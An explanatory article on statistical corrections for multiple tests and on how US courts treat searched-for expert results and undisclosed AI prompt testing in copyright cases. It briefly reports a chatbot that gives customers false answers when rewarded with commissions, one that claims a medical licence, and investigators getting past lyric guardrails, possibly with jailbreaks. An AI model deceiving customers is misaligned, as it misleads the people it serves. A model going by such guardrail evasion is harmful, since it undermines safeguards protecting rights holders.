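Someone who makes fair bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of turning $1 into $20, no matter when they stop. The expert's money at any moment is an e-value.

With 24 false answers against 12, and no pair in which both were false, the expert would have

(4/3)^24 × (2/3)^12 ≈ 7.7.

That e-value is some evidence that the reward matters, but it falls short of 20. The expert could legitimately continue testing. If false answers continued at the same rates, about 190 more conversations, costing less than $4, would take the e-value past 20. With 40 false answers against 12, the e-value would be about 766, which is far above 20 but below the 1,440 (72 × 20) that a Bonferroni correction for 72 tests would require. The ordinary p-value for the same counts survived its correction, but the e-value is a stricter measure because it lets the expert stop at any time.

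E-values are also easy to combine. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) explains that investigators can multiply them as new data arrive, whereas combining p-values over time usually takes special corrections. If a second expert ran new conversations and got an e-value of 3, the two experiments together would give 7.7 × 3 ≈ 23, enough to reject the null hypothesis. If the second expert instead reported a p-value of 0.2, the experts would still have to agree on how to combine it with the first p-value of 0.036.

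### Sequential tests of language models

Researchers have begun to use these methods on language models. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, designed a test for an auditor who chooses each case in the light of the earlier results. The auditor bets that some sizeable group of cases falls below a required standard. If q is the required success rate and δ a margin below it, each result Y multiplies the running total by

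p(Y; q − δ) / p(Y; q),

which is the probability of that result if the system succeeds at the lower rate, divided by its probability at the required rate. The auditor declares a failure when the total reaches 1/a.

They tried this on a system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but between 58% and 100% depending on the category. When the required agreement rate was 83%, an automated auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories and could show that the system fell short. Some audits needed only about 20 observations.

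This method comes close to what a plaintiff's expert does when searching for lies, and it keeps the search statistically valid because every wrong guess reduces the total. But the expert has to place each bet before seeing the answer and keep a record of all of them. The method also can't estimate how often the system fails on average, since the auditor deliberately looks for difficult cases. An auditor can announce a failure at any time, but Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid procedure can usefully announce a pass before the auditor has used up an agreed budget of cases. Even then, a pass means little if the auditor was bad at finding failures.

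*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) ends data collection once the range of plausible values is narrow enough, and models answers as nested within prompts and prompts within tasks. A party has less to gain from a stopping rule based on precision than from one based on which side the result favours. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) uses the results so far to choose the next prompts, and needed fewer samples than sampling the prompts evenly.

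*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) presents a method in which language models grade every response and people check a selection that depends on the earlier results. The resulting confidence range stays valid no matter when the checking stops. This would let an expert grade thousands of transcripts without trusting the automated grader or reading every transcript.

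### The case against correcting

Some respected statisticians and epidemiologists oppose routine correction. Kenneth Rothman, the founding editor of the journal *Epidemiology*, declared that "No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons", a position that *Frequentist versus Bayesian approaches to multiple testing* calls extreme. According to *A comprehensive review of methodologies and application*, Rothman objects to the starting assumption that chance explains every finding, because science presumes that nature follows discoverable laws. Correction also makes researchers miss real effects. *The Impact of COVID-19 on Mortality in Italy* attributes to Greenland a related warning that unthinking adjustment can be misleading and even dangerous, and it gives an airport metal detector as an example of a case where a miss can do serious harm.

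These are good reasons for a researcher not to discard a weak signal, especially if a chatbot may be giving dangerous advice, but much weaker reasons for a court to accept one. A reader who sees all 72 results can judge the best one in context without a formal correction, but a party in a lawsuit chooses which results to show. Someone who finds a weak signal in a chatbot can also usually check it with new conversations the same day, which an epidemiologist can't do with a disease.

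An expert who did not correct for multiple tests might also point out that medical researchers often don't. *Prevalence of Multiplicity and Appropriate Adjustments Among Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trials* found that only 85 of 300 trials had adjusted all their primary analyses. But the fact that this omission is common does not reduce the risk of false positives.

Gelman and colleagues have a different objection. They rarely believe that an effect is exactly zero, so they worry less about false positives than about getting an effect's direction or size badly wrong. Bonferroni leaves the estimate where it is and widens the range around it. A multilevel model moves the estimates towards each other, and moves the noisiest ones most. Suppose the buyer's 72 specifications showed an average rise of 1 point, and the true effects varied around that with a standard deviation of 2 points. The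 reported 6-point rise has a standard error of 2.9, so the model would give it a weight of

2² / (2² + 2.9²) ≈ 0.32

and estimate the effect at 1 + 0.32 × 5 ≈ 2.6 points, with a 95% range from about −0.6 to 5.8. This answers a more useful question than whether the result is significant, and it repairs the exaggeration that selection causes, which Bonferroni does not.

For a court, though, the multilevel model is harder to check, and its result depends on which specifications are included. The shop could add dozens of weak incentives to pull the estimate towards zero. An expert could also try several models and report the one that most helps their side. The multilevel model works best when the parties have agreed on the specifications and Bonferroni or Holm is used as a simple check.

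Loss of power is the most practical objection, and a chatbot makes it unusually cheap to answer. The number of conversations needed in each group to detect a rise from 6% to 12% is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (0.06 × 0.94 + 0.12 × 0.88) / 0.06²,

where z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power and z₁ depends on the threshold. At the 5% level, z₁ is 1.96 and n is about 353. At the corrected level of 0.0007, z₁ is 3.39 and n is about 805. At two cents a conversation, the larger test costs $32 instead of $14, and running all 24 sets at that size would cost about $773. Grading nearly 39,000 conversations would probably cost more than holding them. These figures also treat the conversations as independent, so a claim about customers in general would need many prompts as well.

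A cheaper option for a party that has already searched is to fix every detail of its best specification and run one confirmatory test, with 353 new conversations in each group, at the ordinary 5% level. This avoids the argument over which tests belong in the family, provided it is the only such test. If the shop has withdrawn the version that the buyer used, nobody can run a new test, and the best the court can get is a correction of the old results.

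### Searches that nobody disclosed

No correction works if the litigant doesn't disclose every test they ran. Bonferroni and Holm require the number of tests, the permutation method requires the data from all of them, and a multilevel model fitted only to the successful tests will estimate a large effect. E-values have the same problem, because a litigant who computes 72 of them and shows the court only the largest has proved very little.

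Partial disclosure can be more misleading than none, because the correction makes the report look careful. Suppose the buyer's expert discloses ten of the 72 tests, including the best one, and applies Bonferroni to those ten, which sets the threshold at 0.005. If the reward had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one of the 72 fell below that threshold would be about 30%, instead of the 5% implied by the correction. The court could not tell from the expert's arithmetic, which would be correct, that the other 62 tests had been run.

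## How courts have treated statistics found by searching

The buyer's expert has a p-value of 0.036 and 71 other tests that nobody has mentioned. Before a jury can hear the p-value, a judge has to decide whether the expert's evidence is reliable enough to admit. American courts have dealt with similar searches in a dispute over job cuts, where the opponent could see how many comparisons the expert had made, and in a prosecution over a drug trial, where the public could not.

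### The test for expert evidence

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court required federal trial judges to keep unreliable expert evidence from juries. It suggested that they consider whether anyone can test the expert's method, whether other specialists have reviewed it and generally accept it, what standards control its use, and its known or potential error rate. No single factor is decisive. State courts have their own rules, though many follow *Daubert*.

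Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence allows expert testimony if the expert is qualified and the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable methods, and reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case. Since December 2023, the rule has expressly required the party offering the expert to show the judge that the testimony more likely than not meets these conditions. The Supreme Court had adopted that standard of proof long before, but Judge Jesse Furman's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) explains that many courts had been treating the conditions as questions of how much weight the testimony deserved, rather than whether to admit it.

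If a judge excludes an expert's opinion, the jury never hears it, and a party with no other evidence may lose without a trial. If the judge decides that a flaw affects only the opinion's weight, the jury hears the opinion and the other side's criticism, and decides how much to believe.

The buyer's expert would pass much of the *Daubert* test, because statisticians have used and reviewed this kind of calculation for about a century. The weak point is how the expert applied it. After a search through 72 tests, the method no longer limits false positives to 5%, so an expert who testifies to that figure gives the judge the wrong error rate. The opinion may also lack sufficient data, since it rests on 400 conversations out of 9,600.

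This objection would not bar the transcripts, so a judge could exclude the p-value and the claim that the reward caused the false answers but still admit the transcripts as proof of what the chatbot told the tester.

A judge who doesn't know about the other tests can't take them into account, and the opponent may not find them in time. Tortini's *Discovery of Retained, Testifying Statistician Expert Witnesses (Part 1)* (2015) criticises *Cook v. Rockwell International*, in which the court refused to make admission depend on whether an opposing expert could verify the work. Its author, a lawyer, warns that it is too late to complain about missing analyses once the parties are arguing about admissibility. Only the buyer's side knows how many tests its expert ran. The buyer has to prove that the opinion is reliable, and the 2023 wording gives a judge a firmer basis for asking for that number.

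### Karlo and the five age groups

In March 2009, Pittsburgh Glass Works dismissed about 100 of its 876 employees. Several of them sued, claiming that the cuts had fallen disproportionately on workers over 50. Their expert, the management professor Michael Campion, compared dismissal rates above and below the ages of 40, 45, 50 and 55. The gap at 40 was not significant, with a p-value of about 0.13. At the three higher ages, the gaps were between 2.15 and 2.46 standard deviations, or p-values between about 0.032 and 0.014.

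The company's expert, James Rosenberger, counted five age groups and used the Bonferroni correction, which lowered the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.01. None of Campion's results met it. In *Karlo et al v. Pittsburgh Glass Works, LLC*, Judge Terrence McVerry (2015) excluded the analysis. He cited errors in Campion's list of employees, among other reasons, but criticized the missing correction most bluntly, calling the work "data-snooping, plain and simple".

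Campion argued that he had started with the hypothesis that the risk of dismissal rises with age, and had tested it at a few logical age cutoffs instead of trying every possibility. He also noted that nearly all the tests were significant, and compared this to repeating a study with different samples. That comparison overstates the evidence, because everyone over 55 is also over 45, so the same dismissals count several times. But the number of significant results still matters. With four comparisons, none of Campion's three findings would remain significant under the Bonferroni correction, while all three would under the Benjamini-Hochberg method.

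The two sides could also have argued about which tests belonged in the family. Campion ran five further analyses, which added earlier dismissals, retirements or both. If each used the same four ages, there were 24 comparisons in all, and Rosenberger's count was too low.

In *Rudolph Karlo v. Pittsburgh Glass Works LLC*, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit overturned the exclusion in 2017. It held that McVerry had been too strict in rejecting the opinion over one missing calculation without asking whether Campion still had "good grounds" for it, but it did not decide that Campion was right. The court explained that a missing correction may reduce only the weight of the evidence, in which case the opponent can attack the evidence through cross-examination and contrary evidence.

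But the court added that a flaw can be serious enough to justify exclusion. It cited a Texas securities case in which the judge applied Holm's correction because the expert had made so many comparisons. That judge relied on an article warning that false findings are common once a researcher makes 20 to 40 comparisons, and the buyer's expert made 72.

The court also discussed experts who choose age groups to produce a particular result, and accepted that this may invalidate the usual significance tests. It suggested checking whether the result holds at other ages and whether the expert can justify the chosen ages without relying on the data. Both checks suit the warranty test, where the buyer's expert reported the framing with a commission on each warranty. A court could ask whether the other five framings gave similar results and why the expert chose that one. A good answer would be that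 the shop's own instructions mention a commission.

A lawyer should be careful about relying on *Karlo* now. The court reasoned that mistakes in calculating or interpreting a study's results ordinarily affect only the weight of the evidence, and the 2023 amendment was adopted because courts had left too much to the jury in this way. The buyer would have to persuade the judge that the expert applied the method reliably, and could not leave the question to cross-examination.

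A more important difference between *Karlo* and the buyer's case is that Campion had reported the comparison that failed. Rosenberger could therefore count the age groups, recalculate the threshold and explain the problem to a jury. Cross-examination is a reasonable remedy for a search like that, but it does little about 71 tests the cross-examiner doesn't know about.

### Harkonen and the missing analyses

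Scott Harkonen was the chief executive of InterMune, which hoped to sell its drug Actimmune for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal lung disease. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (2013) gives the prosecution's account of the company's clinical trial. The trial missed its main outcome, survival without worsening lung function (p = 0.52), and all ten secondary outcomes. The most promising secondary outcome was overall survival, ranked seventh, with 40% fewer deaths and a p-value of 0.084.

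InterMune's chief biostatistician, Michael Crager, then looked at patients with better lung function and got a p-value of 0.024. Harkonen ordered an analysis that split patients into mild, moderate and severe cases, as the company defined them, and then another that combined the mild and moderate cases. In the combined group, 6 of 126 patients on the drug died (4.8%), compared with 21 of 128 on the placebo (16.4%), for a p-value of 0.004. Among the severe cases, patients on the drug died more often than those on the placebo.

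In August 2002, InterMune announced in a press release that the trial demonstrated a survival benefit, with 70% fewer deaths among patients with mild to moderate disease. The company disclosed that the main outcome had not reached significance, but not that all the secondary outcomes had failed too or that it had chosen the subgroup after seeing the data.

Thomas Fleming, the biostatistician who chaired the trial's data monitoring committee, told the jury that a p-value needs context, just as someone judging a marksman who hit a target would want to know how many shots he took. The trial's plan listed 19 outcomes, including eight exploratory ones. A Bonferroni correction for those 19 outcomes alone would lower the significance threshold to about 0.0026, so the result of 0.004 would not be significant. Correcting for the later subgroups would lower the threshold further, but nobody can say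 exactly how far because the company could have kept redrawing them.

The jury convicted Harkonen of wire fraud and acquitted him of misbranding the drug. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation, with six months of home confinement, and fined him $20,000. In *United States v. W. Harkonen* (2013), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction in an unpublished, nonbinding decision. It held that a misleading statement can be fraudulent even if it is not literally false. The court relied on evidence of intent, including Harkonen's remark that he would "cut that data and slice it" until he got the results he wanted. He had also kept some of the analyses from the FDA so the company wouldn't seem to be searching for a better result.

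Critics thought a scientist had been punished for an interpretation. Schachtman Law, a blog on scientific evidence, argued that Harkonen had drawn an inference, that an inference is an opinion, and that Fleming's contrary opinion did not make it false. The blog warned that the same standard would put many expert witnesses in prison. After the verdict, Harkonen submitted statements from experts who thought the data could support a survival benefit. The appeal court refused to overturn the verdict on evidence that the jury had never considered.

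The criticism has some force regarding the word "demonstrated." A p-value of 0.084 doesn't show that a drug fails to prolong life, and an earlier study of 18 patients had given some reason for hope. A scientist could reasonably have called the result promising. But the criticism doesn't account for what the press release left out. The Ninth Circuit drew this distinction when it explained that Harkonen was on trial for how he presented the results, not for his scientific methods. Stanford Law School's *U.S. v. Harkonen* (2013) likewise points out that the prosecution had to prove intent to defraud, so a disagreement about statistics alone would not have been enough.

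The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2013 (*Harkonen v. United States*). Harkonen then tried to have his conviction set aside through a rarely used procedure, but the Ninth Circuit rejected the attempt in 2017. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021. InterMune had already run a new clinical trial with survival as its main outcome, and stopped it in 2007 because the drug showed no benefit.

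*Harkonen* is a criminal case about a press release, so it is more relevant to what a company tells the public, and it does not decide when a court should admit an expert's test. If the shop ran 14 tests and advertised only the one that found no lies, every word of the advertisement might be true. *Harkonen* suggests that the advertisement could still be fraud if the shop meant to mislead customers.

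The shop would be much safer if it disclosed all 14 tests. The Department of Justice contrasted Harkonen's conduct with *ONY v. Cornerstone Therapeutics* (2013), in which the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit rejected a false-advertising claim over a scientific article about a drug. The article's authors had accurately described their data and methods. An author who does that can draw a debatable conclusion, because readers have the information they need to dispute it.

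### The judges' manual and pilot surveys

Federal judges often use the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* to answer statistical questions. The Federal Judicial Center and the National Academies released its fourth edition on 31 December 2025, and Dechert's *New Manual on Scientific Evidence Offers Updated Rule 702 Roadmap for Courts* predicts that courts will consult it when ruling on admissibility.

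The third edition of the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2011) warned that if an analyst makes enough comparisons, some will almost certainly be statistically significant by chance. It also said that formal corrections are of little use when an analyst has tried and rejected many models before settling on one. In that situation, it advised judges not to be too impressed by significance and to ask how the analyst arrived at the final model. This advice applies to the garden of forking paths as well as to searches in which the comparisons can be counted.

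The third edition also discussed consumer surveys, which are the long-established litigation experiments closest to tests of AI systems. In a trade mark case, for example, a party might show shoppers two packages and ask whether the same company makes both. Survey experts normally pilot the questions first, and the manual described this as good practice because it reveals questions that people misunderstand. According to the manual, the federal rules may require a testifying expert to disclose pilot work that forms a basis for the opinion. The manual said the position was more complicated if another expert ran the pilot and the testifying expert learned of it only through the lawyer's advice.

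A pilot survey usually involves 25 to 75 people, which is enough to show that a question is confusing but rarely enough to show which of two similar wordings gives the client a better result. The buyer's expert can pilot each wording of a chatbot test on 400 conversations for $8 and see which one favours the buyer. Calling both "pilots" is misleading, because a run that compares the reward and no-reward groups counts as another test.

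### When a language model does the grading

Litigants are already arguing about whether an expert can rely on an AI grader. *Authors* (Mealey's, 2026) reported in August that authors in a proposed copyright class action had asked a federal judge in San Francisco not to exclude their expert. The expert had used a language model as a judge in tests of an AI model, and concluded that the tested model had memorised authors' works and styles. The plaintiffs argued that the use of a language model was no reason to exclude this opinion. The report describes the plaintiffs' side of a pending dispute, so it is not a precedent.

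The English court in the Getty case treated the flaws in both sides' tests mainly as a question of how much weight to give the evidence. That approach was easier because a judge decided the case without a jury.

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, argues that existing rules in the United States already require testifying experts to show that their AI tools are reliable, according to the abstract in Solum (2026), *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*. An expert who uses an AI grader can do this by having people grade a random sample of the same transcripts. If the grader agrees with them on 94 of 100, the true rate of agreement is probably between about 87% and 98%. The expert should check the reward and no-reward groups separately, in case the grader makes more mistakes in one of them.

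This gives the court the grader's error rate, but the court also needs the false-positive rate of the search, which even a perfect grader would not lower. A lawyer who attacks only the grader might never ask how many tests it graded.

### Proposed Rule 707

The federal judiciary has considered a separate rule for AI evidence, proposed Rule 707, which would apply the reliability conditions of Rule 702 to AI output that a party offers without an expert. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association called the rule redundant. Others thought its original wording, "machine-generated" evidence, was too broad.

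In May 2026, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules decided not to move proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 forward. It revised the draft and planned to consult specialists in the autumn. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The rule's prospects now look worse, since Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI project.

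Even if the rule took effect, it would not cover the buyer's test, because the buyer has an expert and Rule 702 already applies. It would probably not cover an investigator's transcript like the one in Pennsylvania's case against Character Technologies either. The revised draft covers only output that would count as expert testimony if a human witness gave it. That transcript shows that a chatbot claimed to have a medical licence, and nobody is relying on the chatbot's expertise.

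The rule could matter if a party filed an AI grader's verdicts on thousands of transcripts without calling anyone to explain them. It might also apply if a party in a federal case relied on a chatbot's account of its own design, as Starbuck relies in Delaware on Gemini's statement about "engineered bias". A human witness would normally need expertise to explain how Google built the system.

Bellin would instead extend the hearsay rule to statements by AI. The rule generally stops a witness from repeating another person's statement to prove that it is true. The extended rule would cover the Gemini statement, though exceptions might let it in. It would not cover the chatbot's answer about water damage, because the buyer offers that answer as a false statement.

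Furman includes a draft note that lists questions for judges to consider under the revised rule, including what records the AI system keeps, what it deletes, whether anyone can reproduce its output, and whether the opponent has access to it. These are sensible questions about an AI grader, but they concern the system that produced the evidence, not the party's choice of which results to show. A party could answer all of them fully and still file one result out of 72.

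## Unreported tests by lawyers and investigators in United States courts

A judge can ask the buyer's side how many tests it ran, but the buyer may have legal grounds to keep the answer from the shop. American law lets a party withhold from the other side much of what it prepares for a lawsuit. Since 2024, federal judges in California have had to decide whether this protection covers failed attempts to get a particular output from an AI system. In the three main cases, all about copyright, the plaintiffs had prompted the defendant's system, filed the outputs that helped them and withheld others.

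### Work product and waiver

Work product is material that a party or its representatives prepare because they expect litigation. The Supreme Court established protection for it in *Hickman v. Taylor* (1947), and that protection is now part of Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. It lets lawyers investigate a case without handing their notes to the other side. The protection does not cover documents that a company would have created anyway, so the shop could use it to withhold tests that its lawyers ordered after the buyer sued, but normally not routine tests from before the chatbot's launch.

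Fact work product records information such as a measurement or what a witness said. An opponent can obtain it by showing a substantial need and no practical way to get the equivalent elsewhere. Opinion work product reveals a lawyer's impressions, conclusions or legal theories. The Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind federal courts in California, calls it "virtually undiscoverable". A failed prompt has elements of both. The chatbot's correct answer is a fact, but a list of 300 prompts shows what the lawyer suspected and how the lawyer tried to prove it.

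A party can waive this protection. Under what courts call the fairness principle, a party can't rely on part of its protected material and withhold what the opponent needs to answer it. The waiver extends only far enough to remove the unfair advantage. It rarely reaches opinion work product, because the opponent must show that the lawyer's thinking is at issue and that it has a compelling need for the material.

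### Tremblay v. OpenAI

The novelist Paul Tremblay and other authors sued OpenAI for allegedly training ChatGPT on their books without permission. According to Akin Gump's *Court Protects AI Prompt Testing as Work Product in Copyright Suit* (2026), they filed an exhibit of prompts asking ChatGPT to summarise the books, with the resulting summaries. OpenAI asked for the rest of the testing they had done before suing, including the prompts and outputs that did not support their claims, the testers' account information, and any documentation of the process. The plaintiffs offered only the full conversations behind the examples in the exhibit.

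In June 2024, Magistrate Judge Robert Illman ordered the authors to produce everything. (Magistrate judges decide many discovery disputes in federal courts, and a party can ask the case's district judge to review their rulings.) Illman considered the negative results and account settings closer to bare facts than to legal opinion. He held that even if they revealed some of the lawyers' thinking, the authors had waived the protection by filing a large subset of the results. The authors also argued that OpenAI could question ChatGPT on its own. Illman replied that OpenAI couldn't reproduce the tests without the exact prompts and settings, according to the legal news site eDiscovery Today.

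District Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín reversed the order that August. The prompts were opinion work product because the lawyers had written them and they contained the lawyers' "mental impressions and opinions about how to interrogate ChatGPT". OpenAI had said, without much support, that it needed the material to test the authors' allegations. eDiscovery Today's *Motion for Relief in Prompts and Outputs Production Order Granted* quotes the judge's conclusion that OpenAI had not shown that those impressions were at issue or that it had a compelling need for them.

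Illman was right that the failed prompts would help OpenAI assess the successful ones, and Martínez-Olguín had good reason to think that a prompt's wording can reveal a lawyer's strategy. The number of failed prompts reveals much less about that strategy, but OpenAI had asked for everything, so neither judge had to decide whether it could have the number alone.

### Concord v. Anthropic: from refusal to counts

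The identity of the person typing mattered early in a lawsuit by Concord, Universal and other music publishers against Anthropic, whose chatbot Claude they accuse of reproducing song lyrics. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), the district court dismissed the publishers' original claims about infringement by Claude's users because alleging that unidentified users might ask for lyrics was not enough. The court allowed the publishers to amend those claims.

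The publishers had produced 4,659 pairs of prompts and outputs from their own investigation, which they said were all the ones they had relied on. Anthropic wanted the rest, arguing that the complaint's allegation of copying "on a massive scale" would be unconvincing if each success had taken hundreds of failed attempts.

In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen refused to make the publishers give Anthropic their failed prompts. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Joint Discovery Submissions* (2025), she agreed with the *Tremblay* decision that these prompts were work product. The publishers had waived some protection by relying on the successful prompts, but Anthropic had asked for too much, including, in one request, every prompt they had entered into Claude for any purpose. The request was also premature, because the publishers had so far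 used the outputs only as examples and nobody yet knew how they would try to prove copying on a massive scale. Van Keulen left Anthropic free to ask again for specific facts behind specific contentions.

The same order settled the size of a random sample of Claude's records. In March, van Keulen (2025) had told Anthropic to produce a statistically significant sample and barred it from later arguing that the sample did not represent the six months of records it came from. The parties agreed on a confidence level of 95% and expected about 6 relevant records in every 100,000. The number of records needed is roughly

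n = 1.96² × (1 − p) / (p × e²),

where p is the expected share of relevant records, 0.00006, and e is the margin of error as a fraction of that share. Anthropic proposed a margin of 25%, which needs about 1 million records, and the publishers proposed 5%, which needs about 26 million. Van Keulen chose about 11.3%, or 5 million. A sample of that size should contain about 300 relevant records, give or take 34.

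Anthropic said that it had guardrails to stop Claude from reproducing lyrics, and by October the publishers had explained that they planned to show these did not work. They would rely partly on Anthropic's records and partly on the lyrics their investigators had obtained despite the guardrails. Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Joint Discovery Dispute Statement Regarding the Court's October 12, 2025 Order* (2025) quotes van Keulen's finding of a "limited and narrow waiver". She reasoned that if the publishers were going to present occasions when the guardrails failed, Anthropic was entitled to learn how often they had worked.

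Van Keulen ordered the publishers to disclose overall figures for their investigation. They also had to state how many of their own prompts were in the random sample, how many of those had produced lyrics, and how many had triggered the guardrails or otherwise failed. The sample figures mattered because Anthropic had drawn the sample from all of Claude's records, including conversations with the publishers' investigators. If 30 of the 300 or so relevant records came from investigators, a tenth of the apparent evidence about ordinary users would show only what the litigants had done.

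Anthropic had asked for the investigators' usernames so it could separate the two groups itself. Van Keulen refused because Anthropic could have used the usernames to look up the prompts. She also refused to let it question a corporate representative about the investigation.

### The 15,000 matched records

The parties then disagreed about a second set of records, about 15,000 conversations that Anthropic had produced after searching the same six months for matches to the titles or lyrics of the songs in the lawsuit. Anthropic wanted the same three numbers for this set, and asked the publishers to promise not to use it as evidence that the guardrails were ineffective. The publishers refused to promise this because the set contained what they considered infringement by real users.

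The publishers objected that the 15,000 records were not a random sample, so figures from them could mislead. They also feared that Anthropic could use the figures to work out which prompts were theirs, which would be easier in a smaller set. They said they didn't intend to rely on the copies of their own prompts in the set. Anthropic replied that it still needed the denominator for any successes the publishers relied on, and that the publishers could explain the set's limitations at trial. It also argued that such numbers were not work product, since a party that withholds documents normally has to describe them.

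The publishers were right about the statistics. If a prompt did not mention a song's title, the search would find the conversation only when it contained the lyrics. The set would therefore include indirect requests that succeeded but might miss ones that failed. A success rate calculated from it could be too high, and would be a poor measure of Claude's answers in general. But Anthropic could still use the numbers to see how many of the apparent infringements investigators had produced.

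Van Keulen ordered the publishers to disclose the counts. According to *Magistrate Judge van Keulen agrees with Anthropic*, a post on the AI copyright blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, she also barred Anthropic from asking about the counts in any deposition. This ban protected the publishers' strategy but made the counts harder to check, because Anthropic could not ask a witness how the publishers had defined a success.

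### The numerator and the denominator

Anthropic still wanted the prompts themselves. It had asked District Judge Eumi Lee to reverse the parts of the October order that denied it discovery, and it also made a new request to van Keulen. In her *Order re Discovery Disputes* (2025), van Keulen asked for the full transcripts of three depositions and scheduled a hearing for 16 December. Atkins (2025), in *Anthropic Seeks Music Publishers' Claude IP Testing Data*, reported that the publishers criticised the request at the hearing as an overbroad third attempt to get past the work-product protection.

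Two days after the hearing, van Keulen granted much of Anthropic's request for prompts and outputs. The publishers now planned to call their investigator and client witnesses to testify that they had got past the guardrails with prompts that "anyone could do". A jury can't assess that claim from totals. eDiscovery Today's *Anthropic's Requests for Production of Prompts and Outputs Granted in Part* reports that van Keulen thought the claim raised questions about how the successful prompts differed from the unsuccessful ones, whether the investigators had used jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards), and whether ordinary users would write anything similar.

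She treated the tests differently according to who ran them and what the publishers wanted to prove:

| Tests | What the publishers wanted to prove | What Anthropic could have |
|---|---|---|
| By investigators and client witnesses after the lawsuit began | That ordinary prompts could defeat the guardrails | Every prompt and output, with counts |
| By the lawyers themselves after the lawsuit began | No testimony planned | No prompts |
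| Before the lawsuit | That lyrics were easy to obtain, and that Anthropic infringed willfully | Counts only |
| The publishers' own records in the random sample | That the guardrails were ineffective | Counts only |

Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Split decision* notes that the order covered prompts that lawyers had drafted and given to an investigator or client witness to run. For the tests before the lawsuit, van Keulen thought the content of the failed prompts mattered less than the fact that some prompts had worked. Anthropic could cross-examine the witnesses effectively using the ratio of successes to failures.

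Van Keulen also thought the publishers had read her October order too narrowly. If they were "supplying the numerator", she wrote, Anthropic was "entitled to discover the denominator". The parties disagreed about how to classify some outputs, such as lyrics Claude had made up, so she ordered separate counts of successes, disputed results, refusals by the guardrails and other harmless outputs. She accepted that some of these categories were subjective.

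The disputed category is particularly useful because a party that counts its own results can choose a definition that favours it. If the buyer had to report only the number of false answers in each test, the total would depend on whether the buyer counted "water damage should normally be fine" as false. A separate count of disputed answers would at least let the shop see how much the result depended on that choice.

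### Disney v. Midjourney

Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. are suing Midjourney, whose system generates images and video, for copying their characters. The studios agreed to hand over the prompts for the images in their complaints, along with the other images Midjourney generated from those prompts at the same time. Midjourney also wanted the prompts and outputs that the studios had not used. It argued that the studios could otherwise exaggerate the number of infringing images, distort the damages and pass off images they had engineered as the work of ordinary subscribers.

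On 15 June 2026, Magistrate Judge Joel Richlin held that the unused prompts were "core" work product because they necessarily revealed the lawyers' thinking. He also saw little harm in withholding them, calling them "infinitesimal" compared with the tens of millions of subscribers' prompts associated with the studios' works. The parties were completing a plan to sample the subscribers' prompts.

Midjourney also argued that the studios had given up the protection by typing the prompts into its service, since its terms make prompts and outputs public by default. Richlin disagreed, because investigating an opponent is a normal part of litigation. But he added that Midjourney was free to look for the studios' prompts in its own records. This is hard to reconcile with van Keulen's refusal to give Anthropic the usernames for fear that it would find the publishers' prompts. A developer that can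 identify a tester's account without help may already have everything the tester wants to withhold.

The sampling plan was unusually easy to check. ACEDS's *Disney v. Midjourney* (2026) explains that for each group of characters, Midjourney must produce 385 "jobs", each consisting of a subscriber's prompt and the resulting images or video. A fixed mathematical procedure selects the jobs, and Midjourney must list the identifier of every eligible job so the studios can repeat the selection. Repeated prompts count separately, which preserves evidence of how many times a subscriber tried.

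A sample of 385 gives a margin of error of about 5 percentage points at the 95% confidence level. That is precise enough for characters that appear in half of the matching jobs but not for something that happens in 1% of them. No sample of subscribers' prompts, however large, would show how many attempts the studios needed to get the images in their complaints. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Richlin mostly denies Midjourney's motion to compel discovery* (2026) says it is unclear whether the studios ever disclosed that number.

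The law professor Rebecca Tushnet (2026), in *Midjourney can't force Disney to disclose the prompts it used*, argues that if the difficulty of producing an infringing image matters, the ruling makes that difficulty harder to investigate. She disclaims expertise in evidence law but calls the result "directionally wrong" and suggests that courts could shift the burden of proof. If Midjourney showed that it had tried to prevent infringing images, the studios would have to do more to show that its safeguards failed, which they might be able to do without disclosing their lawyers' work.

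The solution requires other evidence. The subscribers' prompts might provide it in Midjourney's case, but a plaintiff who relied only on its own tests could hardly show that safeguards failed without explaining how it got past them.

Midjourney asked the district judge to review Richlin's order (Mealey's, *Midjourney Urges 2nd Look At Movie Industry AI Use Discovery Ruling*, 2026). It argued that the studios should disclose all their prompts and outputs, as well as documents about their own use of AI (Sizov, *Midjourney*, 2026). District Judge John Kronstadt heard the challenge on 17 August. According to the Daily Journal's *Midjourney presses studios for broader AI discovery in copyright case* (2026), he questioned the limits on discovery into the studios' development of AI tools.

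### What decides whether a party must disclose

The *Tremblay* and *Midjourney* rulings seem to depend on who wrote the prompts. But van Keulen ordered the publishers to produce some prompts that lawyers had written, because an investigator or client witness had run them. A prompt's wording reveals just as much about the lawyer's thinking when someone else runs it. Who ran the prompts mattered because the publishers wanted those people to testify about the results.

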